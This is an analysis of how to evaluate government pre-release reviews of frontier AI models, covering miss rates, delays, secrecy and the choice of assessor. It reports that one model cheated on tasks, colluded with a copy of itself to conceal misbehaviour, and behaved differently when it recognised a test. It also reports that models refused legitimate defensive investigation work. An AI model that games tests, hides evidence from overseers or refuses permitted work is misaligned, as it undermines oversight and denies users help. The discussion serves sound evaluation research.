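### What a clean record proves

Blind submissions are valuable partly because an ordinary record without failures proves so little. If the chance of a miss in each review is m, and the reviews are independent, the chance of no misses in n reviews is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

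m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reviews without a known miss | Highest compatible miss rate | Years needed at 6.8 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 |
| 40 | 7% | 6 |
| 59 | 5% | 9 |
| 299 | 1% | 44 |

The last column uses the number of full reviews in the earlier screening example. At that pace, officials would need about six years to show that fewer than about 7% of their reviews end in a miss. The models and tests would have changed several times by then, so the early reviews would provide little evidence about the current process.

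Even these figures understate the share of dangerous models a process could miss, because they also count models that aren't dangerous. If 4 of the 20 models were dangerous and officials caught all 4, the formula has to use 4 instead of 20, and the process could still be missing up to 53% of dangerous models.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every miss. If only half are noticed, a clean record over 20 reviews is compatible with a miss rate of 28%. If only one in ten is noticed, the record sets no upper limit, because a process that made a mistake in every review would still have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of a clean record. The assumption is weaker for biology than for cyber. A cyber miss may surface within months, when defenders investigate an intrusion, but a biological miss may surface only after an outbreak, and investigators may never learn that the attacker used a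 model.

### Whether findings change anything

Reviewers can measure their influence by logging each problem, the change they recommended, what the developer did and whether the fix passed a retest. If the log also records how serious each problem was, the share of recommendations that developers carried out is easier to interpret than the number of altered releases. That number would be misleading because it could fall if testers became less thorough or if developers started to submit safer models.

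The public evidence of useful testing is stronger for UK AISI than for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. It also concludes that CAISI's testing of Anthropic's models had little influence on the June suspension, which it attributes to a contest between the President's advisers.

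CAISI may have given its findings to developers in confidence, so its absence from those documents doesn't prove that it found nothing. Listing a vulnerability also doesn't prove that the developer fixed it. Sam Altman told Axios in September that the government's review of Astra had been "productive", according to CBS News, but he did not identify any change it had produced.

### Harm and patching time

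Patching times may fall after a staged release for unrelated reasons. Suppose early partners cut their median patching time from 40 days to 25, while comparable organisations without early access cut theirs from 40 to 34. The partners would probably have improved by about 6 days anyway, so early access accounts for about 9 of the 15 days. Officials should compare partners with organisations of similar size, because partners tend to have larger security teams.

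Anthropic's Glasswing figures have no such comparison group. By the company's count, maintainers had patched 12% of reported open-source flaws by November, but nobody knows what share they would have patched if security researchers had found the same flaws more slowly. The government could settle this for some software with a trial that gives half of a group of volunteer projects, chosen at random, paid help with repairs immediately and gives the other half the same help two months later.

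Actual harm is harder to use as evidence. The number of recorded cyberattacks also depends on criminals' interests, software sales and reporting habits, so only a large effect would show up in national totals. Major biological attacks are too rare for yearly counts to show whether the process works. If they happened on average once in 50 years and a review halved the rate, the chance of seeing none in a decade would rise only from 82% to 90%. Officials can instead run exercises that measure how many suspicious test orders DNA suppliers stop and how long laboratories take to identify an unfamiliar outbreak.

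### Delay and cost

Delay is the simplest of the six measures to collect. The developer and the government should both record when testers got working access, when officials decided, and when the developer would have released the model without a review. The last date matters because some of the wait may be voluntary. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days, but OpenAI favoured some form of phased release, so the government probably added fewer than 13 days to the wait.

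Reviewing harmless models also causes delays. In the earlier example, the screen sent 3.2 harmless models a year to full review. If each waited the full 30 days, the delays would total 96 days a year, with no gain in safety.

Customers' reactions are harder to measure. In an August letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators warned that unpredictable interventions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension of Anthropic's models. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and a share price doesn't show how many customers switched. A survey of businesses that lost access in June would be better evidence.

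The senators' other example is more concrete. During the July attack, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing the work. Developers' safeguards caused this problem, not a government review, but an evaluation of the process should still count it if officials make such safeguards a condition of release.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that it is being tested, for example because the network is unusually tidy or the task resembles its training exercises. It could then behave more cautiously than it would with real users, or perform below its ability. This especially affects tests of what a model tends to do, because a model can pass them by following the rules only when it detects signs of a test.

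METR (2026) encountered this problem in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

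METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported the model's fairly overt cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. This inference is reasonable for misbehaviour that leaves traces, but it doesn't show how much subtler misbehaviour went unseen. METR also accepted that if later models appear much better behaved, they may have improved or they may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't determine which, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

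Under a government protocol, testers can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test to see whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. They can also read the model's chain of thought, as METR did, but this helps only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that text look harmless. METR considers OpenAI's restraint on this point good practice. Officials can also compare test behaviour with logs of ordinary work from the developer's monitored internal use. A large difference would mean that the test score is a poor guide to how the model will behave for users.

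The main remedy for capability tests is stronger elicitation, such as extra training on similar tasks, which can bring out an ability that a model withholds. A sharp rise in its scores after very little training would suggest that the ability was already there. A small rise is only limited reassurance that the model is not withholding an ability, because the training may have been the wrong kind.

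### Results that depend on scoring rules

METR's evaluation also shows that one scoring decision can change a result more than twentyfold. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is not how long the model can keep running.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

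| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates vary so widely because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if testers discard the cheated attempts (2 of 5), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the cheated attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

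Counting cheating as failure is right if officials want to know whether the model can do the set task, but a model that cheated may have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success makes more sense in a cyber test, where finding an unintended way in is close to the ability that worries officials. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but makes the interval much wider. METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

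Officials with a fixed threshold would have had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed. If they restricted every model whose interval reached 50 hours, it would pass under the first scoring method and fail under the other two. The protocol must therefore specify the scoring method before testing begins, and reviewers should publish or file the results under all three. When the verdict depends on the method, they should repair the faulty tasks and run them again. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the protocol must specify the wording in advance too.

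Scoring only the final output can hide mistakes an agent made in producing it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way.

### How much to keep secret

The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves. Developers could train on public tasks, and detailed results might show an attacker which model to use for which operation. A realistic task can also reveal what the intelligence agencies know about weaknesses in particular systems. Semafor adds that early knowledge of a model's offensive and defensive uses could give the government a strategic advantage it would want to keep private.

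Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office removed all its public reports from its website. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, since a model can collect scattered details far faster than an analyst can. But the reports had been public for years, so adversaries may already have copies, and the law requires the office to publish the yearly reports it sends to Congress. The Pentagon had already cut the office's staff by about 74%, which made critics suspect it wanted less oversight.

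In a September letter to the President, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress asked for the AI framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories argued that Congress needs these to write a law. They accepted that officials may need to withhold some parts of the framework, and few of its critics want the test questions released.

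De Mooy gives the clearest list of what to publish. She proposes yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with summary reports to Congress. If a review led to a restriction, the public would get prompt notice and a stated reason. She would classify technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end its authority until Congress renewed it.

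With such statistics, outsiders could answer the question about delay directly and begin to answer several others. But if officials review only seven models in a year and restrict one, competitors may guess which company developed it. That is a reason to delay publishing some commercial details, but a weak reason to hide a restriction, because customers will notice it anyway.

Semafor also offers a more innocent explanation for the secrecy, that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. If so, publishing the method might embarrass officials, but it would also let outside experts find mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

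CAISI's silence has made the lack of public evidence worse. In June, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. Citing anonymous sources, it named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI continued to test models internally. In her quoted reply, the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and did not address the instruction.

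Members of both parties then asked about the reported block on CAISI's research. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), dated 30 June, urged the White House to let CAISI publish, and Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce in August asking it to justify the block. Both letters cited public reports, so they don't independently confirm that CAISI was instructed to stop. There is better evidence that it did stop, because the Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, Khanna cited a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI produced in July, which suggests that officials made an exception for that model or for foreign models generally. On the available evidence, CAISI largely stopped publishing, probably under instructions whose wording and scope remain unknown.

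### Who should assess the models

The NSA Director both sets the threshold and applies it. As the Federation of American Scientists objects, this leaves no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch errors. For example, if the threshold is too high, the agency will see a series of models pass and may take this as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The arrangement has practical advantages, since the NSA already has cleared experts and adding a second assessor would use up part of a 30-day review. The objection is also weaker where applying the standard is mechanical. If a model takes over a test network in 26 of 40 runs and the threshold is 20, there is little left to decide. The objection is stronger where results need interpretation, as METR's did, because an agency that can change both the threshold and the treatment of cheating can reach almost any verdict.

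As an alternative, the Federation suggests assessment by federally funded research centres, which it compares to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services after an independent assessment. The centres would need time and money for the extra step, but the Federation considers this manageable because they already work under defence contracts.

These centres would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the NSA, because under the proposal they would be designated by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to report that a defence agency has set its threshold badly. Congress or the White House could reduce this risk by having another department pay for the assessments and by sending the centre's findings to an inspector general and the NSA at the same time.

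A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead split the work between Commerce and the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, and the NSA would carry out mandatory reviews of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. This would partly separate writing the standards from applying them, but it would also make the NSA responsible for reviewing biological risks, an area where other agencies have more expertise.

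Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. They also depend on the developers' terms. METR, for example, worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

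Companies' internal controls can't fill the gap yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse. According to CNA, the signatories of the White House accord aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The external audits they agreed to would be stronger evidence if the auditors' contracts let them report unfavourable findings to the government without the company's approval.
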